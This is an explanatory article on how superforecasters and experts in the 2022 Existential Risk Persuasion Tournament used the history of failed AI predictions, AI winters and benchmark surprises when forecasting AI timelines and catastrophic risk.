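# How superforecasters used AI's history of hype in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

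## The 2022 tournament and how it recorded forecasters' reasons

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants estimated the chances that artificial intelligence, nuclear weapons, pathogens and other causes would kill a large part of humanity by 2030, 2050 or 2100. They also answered several dozen nearer-term questions, many of them about how fast AI would advance, and wrote down the reasons for their forecasts. About half the participants were superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate short-run forecasts, and the rest were experts on the risks.

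The experts gave AI a higher chance of causing catastrophe than the superforecasters did. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's view. Some of the written reasons for doubting fast AI progress relied on history: people had promised a great deal from AI before and the promises had failed, so new ones should be discounted. How much this past-hype argument can explain depends partly on who recorded it and under what rules.

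### The organisers and the participants

Ezra Karger, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, runs FRI with Josh Rosenberg and the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Karger explained the motive for the XPT to Rodriguez and Harris (2024) in a podcast interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The philosopher Toby Ord had recently published *The Precipice*, and many people cited its table of risk estimates, though it held only one person's judgment. Some people then claimed to have foreseen COVID-19. Karger and Tetlock could not find a systematic survey of what a large group thought about such dangers. Earlier estimates were also hard to compare, because some writers on AI risk meant human extinction and others meant something closer to a nuisance. The organisers spent about six months on definitions.

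The word "superforecaster" comes from the Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led in a US government forecasting competition from 2011 to 2015. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the project gave the name to the top 2% of its volunteers each year and put them on teams together. FRI recruited its superforecasters with Good Judgment Inc., the project's commercial successor. Bridget Williams, who wrote up the results on biological risk with FRI, says they had either been labeled superforecasters in a 2015 study or been top performers in the company's later short-run tournaments. They had earned the title on questions such as who would win a foreign election or what the price of gold would be. There was little evidence on whether their skill extended to forecasts about 2050 or to a technical subject like AI.

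FRI recruited the experts more loosely. It advertised, wrote to university departments, laboratories, think tanks and organisations working on existential risk, and asked its professional contacts to spread the word. About 500 people applied. FRI's assistants sorted them by field, and FRI took more AI specialists than climate specialists because it had more questions about AI. Karger calls the group a convenience sample of people willing to spend four months on the project. The sample leaned towards effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI risk is common. A reader commenting on FRI's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* quotes the full report's finding that 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended one of the movement's meetups.

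FRI's publications give different sizes for the two groups. Williams gives 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, as does FRI's full report. Rose Hadshar reverses these figures in a post on AI risk that FRI co-wrote and in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* The first count is right. Hadshar's table on AI risk shows that 88 superforecasters answered, too many for a group of 80, and Williams reports that 89 superforecasters completed the survey before the tournament.

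### The four stages

In the first stage, each participant forecast alone. FRI then put superforecasters and experts on separate teams, mixing AI, nuclear, climate and biology specialists within the expert teams. Members discussed the questions in writing on an online platform and revised their forecasts. In the third stage, FRI merged superforecaster teams with expert teams and asked everyone to update again. In the last stage, the merged teams reviewed other teams' forecasts and arguments, and members submitted their final forecasts. FRI's published medians for the main tournament come from this stage.

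Clancy (2024) writes in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* that a typical participant spent dozens of hours on the tournament, which had 59 questions. Together, participants wrote more than five million words. Karger, who read their exchanges as an administrator, found some excellent and compared others to two ten-year-olds arguing about something they did not understand. In a comment under FRI's announcement, one participant recalled being on a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames and waiting more than a week for feedback. Many people dropped out. Another comment there gives the rates as 19% for superforecasters and 51% for experts.

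Forecasters stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November and its stronger model, GPT-4, the following March. FRI published the results in July 2023, so the first readers judged the forecasts knowing about two systems that the forecasters had not seen. The forecasters did have GPT-3, a language model from 2020, and the new image generators of 2022, and some teams cited recent progress as a reason to expect more.

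### Paying for accuracy and for persuasion

For questions with answers due by 2024 or 2030, FRI set aside grant money for accuracy bonuses. It used a proper scoring rule, a formula under which forecasters expect to earn the most by reporting the probability they actually believe. This does not work for questions about 2100, because few people will think harder today for a small payment that would go to their grandchildren.

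FRI instead used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting other people's forecasts. On each long-run question, participants gave a personal forecast, which earned no reward, and then predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say. The following example uses invented figures and a simplified penalty, the sum of the squared errors in percentage points. Ana thinks a catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening by 2100. She predicts that the superforecasters' median will be 3% and the experts' 8%. The medians turn out to be 2% and 12%, so her penalty is 1² + 4² = 17. Ben thinks the chance is 1% and predicts medians of 2% and 5%. His penalty is 0² + 7² = 49, so Ana gets the better score. FRI can calculate these scores as soon as the forecasts are in, because they don't depend on whose personal forecast is more accurate.

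*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock 2022), a design paper from before the tournament, argues that the method can still draw out honest effort. If a forecaster must predict the answers of careful, accurate people and cannot collude with them, the best guess is whatever a careful person would conclude from the evidence, so the forecaster studies the evidence. The paper also cites an experiment on 1,500 members of the public, in three groups of 500. One group had no incentive, one earned money for accuracy, and one earned money for matching superforecasters' forecasts. The two paid groups did about equally well, and both did better than the unpaid one. But those questions were resolved soon, so the result is weak evidence about forecasts for the end of the century.

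Reciprocal scoring also rewards knowing a group's habits. A forecaster who expects superforecasters to distrust bold claims about AI scores better by predicting that distrust, whether or not it is sound. Superforecasters owed their advantage in these scores to predicting one another, and were no better than the experts at predicting experts. Hadshar notes that they are a small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together. She also reports that participants with higher reciprocal scores tended to give lower estimates of catastrophic risk, but this may not show that the lower estimates came from better judges.

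FRI also paid bonuses to participants who both wrote persuasive rationales, its term for the written reasons behind a forecast, and accurately predicted other participants' forecasts. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock had argued that a probability alone persuades few people and that policymakers need an explanation with it. The bonus gave participants a reason to write out their arguments, but also to choose those most likely to convince a teammate, which might not be the ones that had led them to their own forecast.

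### The questions about AI

Everyone had to forecast the main risks. FRI then gave each participant a random selection of the 45 shorter-run questions, with the option of answering more. The AI questions that matter most for the past-hype argument are these:

| Number | Question | Form of answer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Will AI cause a catastrophe, the death of more than 10% of humans within five years? | Probability by 2030, 2050 and 2100 |
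| 4 | Will AI cause human extinction or reduce the population below 5,000? | Probability by 2030, 2050 and 2100 |
| 44 | When will advanced AI exist? | Year |
| 45–48 | How will the computing inputs to AI change: the size and cost of the largest training runs, the price of processing power, the efficiency of algorithms? | Quantity |
| 51 | Will Nick Bostrom affirm that artificial general intelligence exists? | Probability |
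| Benchmarks | How well will AI do on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, and when will it win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad? | Score or year |

Question 44 required a single system to pass a two-hour Turing test against judges trying to expose it as a machine, use a robot to assemble a complicated model car from written instructions, score highly across the subjects of MMLU, and solve most of a set of programming problems at the level of a job interview. Question 51 depended on Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), saying that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. AGI means, roughly, AI able to do most of what people can do.

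In a survey after the tournament, FRI asked about AGI again, this time defining it as cheap AI systems that could fully replace human labour, or a transformation of comparable depth. The wording made a large difference. The superforecasters' median date for advanced AI in question 44 was 2060, but *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* gives their median chance of AGI by 2070, on the labour definition, as 13%. These forecasts are compatible, because a system could meet all four conditions of question 44 and still leave most jobs to people. Interpreting an XPT forecast about "AGI" therefore requires knowing which question it answered.

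The computing questions cover inputs to a well-known model by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which estimates when developers could afford the computation to train an AI system that would transform the economy. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares the forecasters' answers with Cotra's. In her model, a forecast that hardware prices will fall slowly implies that such a system will come late.

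A benchmark is a fixed test on which researchers score AI systems. MATH uses problems from school mathematics competitions, MMLU uses multiple-choice questions in 57 academic and professional subjects, and QuALITY uses questions about long passages of text. Benchmarks suit a forecasting study because published scores show within a few years whether a forecast was right. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* has since evaluated forecasts on all three and on the Olympiad.

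Eighty-eight superforecasters and about 30 AI experts answered Questions 3 and 4. Only 32 to 34 superforecasters and nine AI experts forecast the date of advanced AI, so one or two people could shift the AI experts' median.

### What a team rationale can show

Each team combined its members' notes in a shared document. According to Williams, the team gave the strongest argument for its median forecast, the case for higher and lower forecasts that it found plausible, and then the main disagreements and uncertainties. FRI's staff summarised these documents across teams, and Hadshar's post on AI risk quotes from them in footnotes. The published arguments were therefore shaped both by the team members who drafted the documents and by the researchers who chose from them. Karger gives the same warning about FRI's summaries of the discussion.

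Each argument in a team rationale is one that somebody on the team offered and a drafter thought worth keeping. Its place in the document usually shows whether it supported a higher or a lower forecast. But the rationales seldom identify who made an argument, so a doubt about fast AI progress on a merged team could have come from a superforecaster, an AI researcher, or a specialist in nuclear weapons. They also don't record how many members agreed, so an argument that eleven of twelve members accepted can look the same as one that a single member made. Williams cautions that forecasters took part in the writing to varying degrees, and that readers should not treat the arguments as a full review of opinion or as a consensus.

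Applying the dropout rates to the starting numbers leaves about 72 superforecasters and 39 experts, and only some of those experts worked on AI. On these numbers alone, an unsigned sentence from late in the tournament is more likely to have come from a superforecaster, but this is weak evidence about any particular sentence. The evidence is stronger when several teams record the same argument, although the teams were not fully independent because they could read one another's work in the last stage.

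### Reference classes and base rates

Many of the arguments in the rationales start from past cases. The cases that a forecaster treats as similar to the current one form a reference class, and the frequency of the outcome within that class is the base rate. Forecasters applied this method most systematically to the XPT's questions on disease. Williams reports that teams most often put the historical rate of a pathogen killing more than 1% of humanity within five years at 0.3% to 0.35% a year. Over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100, a yearly chance of 0.3% compounds to 1 − 0.997⁷⁸, or about 21%, and 0.35% compounds to about 24%. Clancy reports that the superforecasters' final median for a natural pathogen doing this by 2100 was 3.62%. They had started from the historical rate and then lowered the figure substantially, and the reasons in the rationales include vaccines, antibiotics and better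 disease surveillance.

For biological weapons, forecasters' base rates depended mostly on which past events they counted. Those who counted only confirmed attacks large enough to meet a question's terms found a base rate of zero for most questions, while those who wanted to include attempts or suspected attacks started from a higher number.

Advanced AI had not yet arrived, so forecasters who wanted a base rate had no past cases to count. One alternative was to count the many earlier predictions of when it would arrive.

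## How AI predictions had fared by 2022

By 2022, many predicted dates for human-level AI had passed, and no such machine existed. The premise of the past-hype argument was therefore true for those predictions, but it was much weaker for forecasts of measurable progress, such as the best score on a benchmark a year ahead. Some of those forecasts had been too high and others too low, and in July 2022 some turned out to have been far too low.

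### Early promises and the AI winters

The best-known failed predictions come from the field's first two decades. Herbert Simon, one of its founders, said in a 1957 talk that the world already had "machines that think, that learn, and that create", and that in a "visible future" they would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind. He set no date for that, but he predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would write music that critics admired. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997. In 1960 Simon wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do".

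Marvin Minsky, another founder, said in 1961 that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence." He was more definite in 1967, when he wrote that within a generation "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved". The mathematician I. J. Good expected machines to start designing better machines, setting off an explosion of progress. In 1962 he guessed that this would happen in 1978. By 1970 he was predicting a machine far beyond any human intellect by 1994, give or take ten years.

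Muehlhauser (2016), in a review for the funder Open Philanthropy, traced many of these statements to their original sources. Some were less bold than their reputation suggests. In the passage around his 1960 sentence, Simon expected people to keep an economic advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment and some kinds of problem solving, so he may not have meant human-level AI. The most extreme quotation probably isn't genuine. *Life* magazine reported in 1970 that Minsky expected a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years, but Minsky denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal. The article also called Alan Turing "Ronald" and described a robot that could barely travel down a straight corridor as fit to explore the Moon.

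Even with these corrections, Muehlhauser places the peak of AI hype between 1956 and 1973, but he also found prominent doubters from that period. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published a critique of the field's methods in 1965 that Muehlhauser judges largely correct. Muehlhauser thinks that 15 hours of reading and talking to optimists might have left him a believer, but that 40 hours of serious study would probably have persuaded him of Shannon's view. If he is right, a careful person could have recognized the early overconfidence from the technical arguments, without a history of failed predictions.

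The earliest survey he found, from 1972, also shows a divided field. Of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI, 27% expected human-level systems within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% in more than 50 years. The XPT began 50 years later, in 2022, so the largest group's prediction had not yet been proved wrong.

Disappointment twice led to an "AI winter", when funders and companies lost interest in the field. A smaller collapse came before the first winter, when the US government cancelled its funding for machine translation after an advisory committee found in 1966 that no machine could translate general scientific text. Histories usually date the first winter from about 1973. The US defence research agency DARPA cut its spending on AI, and the British government ended support for AI research at all but two universities after a critical report by the mathematician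 James Lighthill. Historians disagree about how deep this winter was. Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher who wrote a history of the field, calls the decade from 1975 "boomtimes" and says that the promise of applications kept overall funding up.

By the early 1980s companies were buying expert systems, programs that apply specialists' rules to a narrow task such as configuring a computer order. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. Researchers who remembered the earlier disappointment introduced the term "AI winter" at a 1984 panel, where they urged colleagues not to overpromise. Investment still fell away in the late 1980s, and the second winter lasted into the 1990s.

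The second AI winter is poor evidence about predictions of AGI, because the excitement before it was mostly about commercial software. Muehlhauser points out that a large collection of AI forecasts contains only three dates for human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992. All three came from extrapolating computer power, not from enthusiasm about expert systems.

### Counting the dates for human-level AI

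Armstrong and Sotala made the first systematic count of AI predictions in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). They used a database that researchers at the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with advanced AI, had compiled from the literature. It held 257 predictions made since 1950, and 95 of them gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each of those 95 to a single year, using the midpoint if the predictor gave a range, or the year the predictor gave a 50% chance.

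The predicted dates varied widely, and experts often differed by 50 years. The most common prediction, made in 34 of the 95 cases (36%), was that AI would arrive in 16 to 25 years. That gives some support to the old joke that AI is always 20 years away. Another joke is that predictors expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the life expectancy of 55 predictors, and only 12 of them had chosen a date within five years of their expected death.

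Only 15 of the predictions had failed by 2012, because most of the other dates were still in the future. The database is hard to use as a track record because a date can be shown to be too early once it passes, but cannot be shown to be too late until the predicted AI exists. All the failures known in 2022 were therefore dates that were too early, and this would have been true even if most of the remaining dates were too late. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that everyone should be much less certain about any date, which allows for earlier arrival as well as later. They did not infer that AI would arrive later than people said.

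Armstrong and Sotala (2012) were wrong to report that experts' predictions about AI looked the same as non-experts' and as failed predictions. The finding had suggested that knowing about AI didn't help people predict when it would arrive. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, discovered that their spreadsheet had no column for expertise. The column they had used recorded how each predictor had reached a date, with "expert authority" as one possible entry. Ray Kurzweil, I. J. Good and several others were counted as experts in one row and non-experts in another. Sotala (2016), in a post with the same title, confirmed the mistake and attributed it to a misunderstanding about how he had coded the data.

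Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by the kind of person who had made them:

| Group | Dates 10 to 25 years ahead | Dates more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

In the sparse data available, people working on AGI were the most optimistic, perhaps because optimists are more likely to choose that work. Other AI researchers were about half as likely to name a date in the near range.

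The collection also drew heavily on a few groups. Muehlhauser sorted the 65 forecasts in an edited version and found that 18 came from a close-knit group of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, 23 from a single series of interviews in 2011 and 2012, and only five from the earliest AI scientists. The compilers moved in some of the same circles, so these forecasts were the easiest for them to find. Muehlhauser advises against drawing strong conclusions from patterns in the data.

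Public predictions make the field look more optimistic than it was, because people who expect little to happen for a long time rarely write books saying so. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2* made a rough comparison between public statements and surveys of similar people, and found that the surveys gave dates 0 to 23 years later.

Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, left a much more detailed record than most. In 1999 he published predictions for 2009, 2019 and later years. Armstrong divided those for 2019 into 105 statements, which 34 volunteers graded on a five-point scale from true to false. About half of their 3,078 grades were "false" and another 15% "weakly false", while "true" and "weakly true" got 12% each. An earlier exercise found that Kurzweil's ten-year predictions, those for 2009, had done better, with about as many right as wrong.

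Much of the list had little to do with AI. The graders unanimously rated five statements false, and these concerned virtual reality and communication, such as phone calls that routinely include three-dimensional images. The statement they rated most accurate was that a human underclass would still exist. Some of the other predictions may have been early. Kurzweil had predicted that most teaching and meetings would be remote, which was false in 2019 and briefly true in 2020 because of the pandemic. His poor score is a reason to discount confident lists of future technology, but it is weaker evidence about when AI will reach human level. His predicted date for a computer passing the Turing test, 2029, was still seven years away when the XPT began.

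### Forecasts of measurable progress

Past forecasts of benchmark scores can show whether people tend to expect too much or too little progress, because a score can turn out higher or lower than forecast. Predicted dates for AGI that have not yet passed cannot show this. By 2022 the largest public collection of benchmark forecasts was on Metaculus, a website that lets anyone enter forecasts and scores them later.

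Charles Dillon examined Metaculus's AI predictions as a volunteer for the research group Rethink Priorities, and one XPT team cited his results. *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* (Dillon, 2021) used the community's forecast a quarter of the way through each question's life. Forty-one resolved questions asked whether some development would happen by a given date. The community's probabilities added up to about 17.5 expected developments, and 11 happened.

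If the questions were independent and the probabilities correct, a count of 11 or fewer had only about a 2.5% chance. But developments in AI tend to speed up or slow down together, which makes a large miss more likely than this. Using the more cautious probabilities from the 25th percentile of forecasters raises the chance to 25%. Every question resolved in less than a year, with a median of 77 days. In a few cases the forecast event did not happen because nobody had tried the task, or because a team had met the technical requirement without submitting its work to a journal.

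The other questions in Dillon's sample do not show the same tendency. On the 16 with numeric answers, progress was faster than forecast on eight and slower on eight. In 14 of the 16, the result fell outside the middle half of the forecast distribution. Well-calibrated forecasts would have produced about eight such results, so the forecasters were overconfident in both directions. Dillon found only weak evidence that they had expected too much progress, and warned against drawing a confident conclusion about how soon AI would advance.

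Hobbhahn (2022), in *How good were our AI timeline predictions so far?*, checked forecasts from the winter of 2020–21 on 22 further Metaculus questions and found decent accuracy and calibration. Results from a larger set of questions came after the XPT. Open Philanthropy had commissioned 111 questions in 2019 for a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes, and 69 had clear answers by June 2023. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, found no overall bias towards fast or slow progress, but forecasters had expected too little progress on benchmarks and too much growth in computing power and in the number of research papers.

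The benchmark questions are more relevant for judging what AI can do. As Prieto notes, some of the computing questions were about a ranking of supercomputers that mostly run numerical simulations and have little to do with training AI. Counts of papers over six months may depend on conference deadlines. A forecaster who lowered every answer to correct for hype would have done better on the computing and paper-count questions but worse on the benchmarks.

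### The surveys of AI researchers

In 2016 Katja Grace asked AI researchers when machines would reach each of 32 milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a good high-school history essay, and 352 replied. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared their median dates with events up to 2023. Six milestones had come earlier than the researchers expected and six later. Only one, beating the best human players at the video game Angry Birds, had not been reached by the date they had been 90% sure of.

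By one count, correcting the researchers' forecasts for hype would have made them less accurate. Ten of the milestones had happened by February 2023, and the researchers' probabilities implied that about nine would have. Their Brier score was 0.21. This score is the average squared gap between a forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. Had they expected every milestone to take 1.5 times as long, the score would have been 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 earned by answering 50% every time. Had they expected everything 1.5 times sooner, it would have been 0.29. The grading involved some judgment, and this count left out the history essay, which Alexander's judges accepted.

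A second survey suggests that the first survey's accuracy was partly luck. Grace asked researchers the same questions in the summer of 2022, while the XPT was running. By Alexander's count, nine milestones were reached sooner than the median answer and none later. The researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of being reached so soon. Some had already been reached before the survey. A program called Pluribus had beaten poker champions in 2019, but the median answer for that milestone was 2027. ChatGPT, released about three months after the survey closed, met five milestones that the researchers had expected to take four to ten years.

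Alexander suspects that respondents were reporting how hard a task sounded, and that a moderately hard task sounded five or ten years away whenever Grace asked. That habit would have produced good forecasts in 2016 and poor ones in 2022, even if respondents knew little about the pace of progress in either year. Between the two surveys, the typical predicted date moved three years later, about half the time that had passed.

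XPT forecasters could not have used these gradings, since they appeared in 2023. They did have one new and very clear result.

### The MATH result of July 2022

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, had paid for forecasts on Hypermind, a platform where forecasters compete for prize money. They predicted the best score that any AI system would have achieved on four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Two of these, MATH and MMLU, also appeared in the XPT. The others tested whether systems could recognise actions in videos and classify images that someone had altered to fool them. The first results were as follows:

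| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The best MATH score was 6.9% when the forecasters started. They didn't expect it to pass 50% until 2025, and even that seemed surprisingly fast to Steinhardt. The results on both MATH and MMLU fell outside the forecasters' 90% probability ranges. Steinhardt later wrote in *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023) that he and experts he had talked to had also underestimated progress.

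The MATH miss was so large partly because of timing. The score came from Minerva, a Google model that raised the record from about 7% to 50%. Google announced it on 30 June, the last day that counted. If the announcement had come a day later, the forecast for 2022 would have been slightly too optimistic, though the forecasters would still have been badly wrong about the speed of progress.

The forecasters may not have tried very hard, since the average payout was about $80 per benchmark. Hypermind's software also limited how wide a range they could enter. But Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast without that limit from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record and an interest in AI. The score of 50.3% was already around the 75th percentile of Samotsvety's forecast for 2026.

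Some forecasters adjusted quickly. In July 2022, Steinhardt and the Metaculus community both forecast the scores for June 2023, and Steinhardt reports that both sets of forecasts were well calibrated. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th. Hypermind's forecasters, who had until mid-August to forecast, again predicted far too low a score on MMLU.

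Steinhardt published the 2022 results in early July, while XPT participants were still making their initial forecasts. At least one participant later cited the MATH score in a written rationale as "a warning to not underestimate future progress".

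## What the teams wrote about failed predictions and hype

Most of the XPT teams that brought up earlier AI predictions used them to argue for caution about forecasting fast progress. FRI's posts quote nine teams, numbered 336 to 344. Five cited past over-optimistic predictions as a reason to expect advanced AI later, or to doubt it would come at all. Team 343 made a related argument, citing AI methods that had stalled.

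The teams distrusted different things. The table sorts their remarks, which come from the footnotes of Hadshar's posts on AI timelines and AI risk. Question 4 asked about human extinction from AI, question 44 about the date of advanced AI, and question 51 about Nick Bostrom affirming that AGI exists.

| What the forecasters distrusted | Team and question |
|---|---|
| Dates that AI had already missed | 336 (questions 4 and 51), 337 (4 and 44) |
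| Ray Kurzweil | 336 (4 and 51), 337 (44) |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | 342 (4) |
| Experts or enthusiasts as a group | 340 (4), 341 (44), 342 (4) |
| Predictions about technology or the future in general | 337 (44 and 51) |
| The Metaculus community | 337 (44), 341 (44) |
| Recent progress as a guide to the future | 341 (44), 343 (44) |

### Missed dates and the people who set them

On the extinction question, team 337 divided its members into "optimists", who thought the risk was low, and "pessimists". The optimists doubted that AI would develop as fast as the pessimists expected, and some doubted that it would reach AGI. They pointed out that "AI development has missed forecast attainment points before". In most of the other rationales, by contrast, an "optimistic" prediction is one in which AI arrives early.

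For AI to cause extinction by 2100, someone must build a capable enough system in time, and the system must then kill almost everyone. AI's history of arriving later than predicted is a reason to lower the probability of only the first step. Hadshar lists this history with the arguments about that step, separately from the teams' arguments about the second, such as the difficulty of reaching people in remote places.

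Team 336 wrote of "previous bold claims on impending AGI (Kurzweil for example) that didn't pan out". The same sentence appears word for word in its rationales on questions 4 and 51, so this is one argument used twice. The team named no specific claim and gave no date. Kurzweil was an odd example, since he had predicted that AI would pass the Turing test by 2029, and that date had not yet arrived.

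Team 337 was more careful on question 44. It wrote that past predictions about today's technology had generally been too optimistic about the pace of progress, though it stressed not always, and that AI predictions seemed to lean the same way. As evidence it cited two Wikipedia articles, one with a section on past AI predictions and the other, in a copy archived in 2010, with a list of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019. Anyone could check that list by 2022, which makes it better evidence than team 336's passing mention. But the team offered these as "good examples" and did not count how many predictions had failed or come true, so its evidence does not provide a base rate.

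On question 51 the same team widened the reference class beyond AI to all predictions about the future. It wrote that the lower probabilities were worth considering because "more often than not predictions of the future tend to be wildly optimistic". That class is large, but few of the predictions in it resemble a 2022 forecast about machine learning.

Team 342 doubted Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who has long argued that advanced AI would probably kill everyone. Unusually, its rationale names the people who made the argument, Chris Fong and someone with the username SnapDragon. They thought Yudkowsky's current views deserved little weight because he was extremely confident, made claims without support and had a record of incorrect predictions. Only the point about his record appeals to history, and the quoted passage does not mention any prediction he got wrong.

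### Experts and the Metaculus community

Team 340 wrote that the predictions of AI experts and enthusiasts had "erred on the side of extreme optimism". It advised taking these predictions, and all expert forecasts, with a grain of salt. This advice treats people working on AGI the same as other AI researchers, who had tended to name later dates. The surveys of researchers that XPT participants could consult had median dates for human-level AI of about 2060, almost four decades after the tournament. A forecaster who distrusted every expert would have had to discount those late dates as well.

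Team 342 gave less weight to people who expected AGI sooner because of "the extreme uncertainty in the field and lack of real experts". But if nobody is a real expert on when AGI will arrive, the people who expect it late don't deserve extra trust either. The team's argument works only if predictions in this field are usually too early, and its one example of this was Yudkowsky.

On question 44, Team 341 argued that experts in any field tend to be hopeful about how quickly it will develop. Team 343 drew its doubts from "Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?", an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. According to the team, they held that current expectations were often too aggressive and that even the best systems were still highly specialised. The team added that judges in an adversarial Turing test, which its question was about, would presumably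 notice if a system lacked general ability. This gives the argument some technical content that a reference to overconfidence alone would lack.

Two teams thought that Metaculus was too optimistic. Team 337 based this on Metaculus's record and cited Charles Dillon's study of resolved AI questions, although Dillon had found only weak evidence of a bias. The Metaculus median for a harder version of question 44 was then 2043, so the Metaculus community would presumably have expected the XPT's version sooner. Team 341 thought that the community was underestimating how hard it would be for one system to learn several tasks when AI had managed almost none of them so far. Hadshar classifies both remarks as claims of optimistic bias, but team 341's objection didn't depend on Metaculus's record.

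Elsewhere in its rationale on question 44, however, team 341 called the predictions of Kurzweil, Metaculus and Cotra one of the stronger arguments for an early date. It wrote that Cotra and Kurzweil had spent a lot of time studying the subject and that the Metaculus community had "a solid track record of accuracy", so it might be wise to defer to them somewhat unless there were strong arguments to the contrary. The rationales thus cite Kurzweil both as a warning and as an authority. Team 341 probably contradicted itself because its members disagreed.

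### The long view and the recent trend

Team 341's description of its disagreement over question 44 is the clearest sign that the past-hype argument affected anyone's forecast. A few members expected advanced AI within a decade, because of recent research trends and the impressive models of the previous year or two. Others expected it much later. The team thought the two groups differed mainly in whether they projected from very recent trends or were "taking the long view", in which AI had been a concept for about 75 years and many optimistic predictions had failed to allow for potential challenges.

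Everyone on the team could have accepted both sets of facts, but they disagreed about which past cases resembled the present one. Some forecasters compared it with every earlier period of excitement about AI, which gave them a long record of disappointment to draw on. Others used only the last few years, when systems had improved rapidly as their size and training data grew, though they had no completed example of where such improvement led.

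Team 343 wrote that earlier approaches to machine learning had also expanded what computers could do, and had then reached the limits of the method. Extending a trend line overlooks the possibility of such a limit, because progress may be following an S-shaped curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, and then levels off. The team argued that while growth is still exponential, nobody can tell when it will start to level off.

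The mathematics supports the team on this point. A standard S-curve has the form L/(1 + e^(−k(t − m))), where L is the ceiling, k the early growth rate and m the date at which the curve reaches half its ceiling. Long before m, this is almost exactly L·e^(k(t − m)). Forecasters can estimate k from data in that period, but many pairs of L and m fit the data equally well. If some measure of AI ability is doubling every year, a ceiling ten times higher can delay the halfway point by about 3.3 years without visibly changing the early curve. The ceiling could be just above the current level or far beyond human ability. This uncertainty is a good reason for a wide range of dates, but a forecaster needs the team's other premise, that earlier methods stalled short of general intelligence, to argue that the middle of the range should be late.

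Some teams also drew comparisons that suggest why progress might slow. Team 343 observed that developers of driverless cars had solved the first 90% of the problem with about 10% of the work, and that returns then diminished. On question 51, Sclmlw, a member of the same team, expected AI to surpass people in a number of areas long before AGI, with the last 5% of the problem much harder than the first 95%. Team 337 cited a paper on machine learning in materials science to suggest that much recent progress consisted of proofs of concept and easy gains, and it expected a slowdown if other fields were similar. These arguments also use past disappointments, but they concern how technical problems get solved, so they don't depend on earlier predictions about AI having failed.

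### Progress that came sooner than expected

The teams also recorded predictions that had been too cautious. Team 343 had warned about stalled methods, but in arguing for an early date it wrote that machine-learning research had lately been "reaching milestones faster than expected" and that researchers had a history of defining tasks that seemed impossible and accomplishing them within a decade or two. On question 3, about an AI catastrophe, the team wrote that progress in particular domains was often ahead of experts' predictions, but added that "domain-specific AI is not the same as AGI."

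That qualification largely explains how both sides could appeal to the record of AI predictions. Teams 336 and 337 were thinking mostly of failed bold claims about AGI and sweeping lists of future technology, while team 343 was thinking of surprises on particular tasks. Their dispute depends on whether success on many separate tasks is progress towards AGI, which neither record of predictions can settle.

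Team 344 put the most weight on past surprises. In its rationale on question 4, one forecaster listed four recent systems: PaLM, a Google language model; Minerva, a related model for mathematics; AlphaCode, which wrote computer programs; and Imagen, an image generator. The forecaster thought that most machine-learning researchers ten years earlier would have considered any of these very unlikely by 2022. After such surprises, the forecaster argued, anyone who said general AI was still far away would need great confidence in their own theory of intelligence. The claim about what researchers would have said in 2012 is a guess, with no survey to support it.

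The team had firmer evidence in that summer's Hypermind results but used them to argue that AI safety was falling behind. Forecasters had predicted too much progress on only one benchmark, classifying altered images, which was also the only one somewhat related to safety. The team called this an isolated data point, which was fair because it came from one benchmark in one year.

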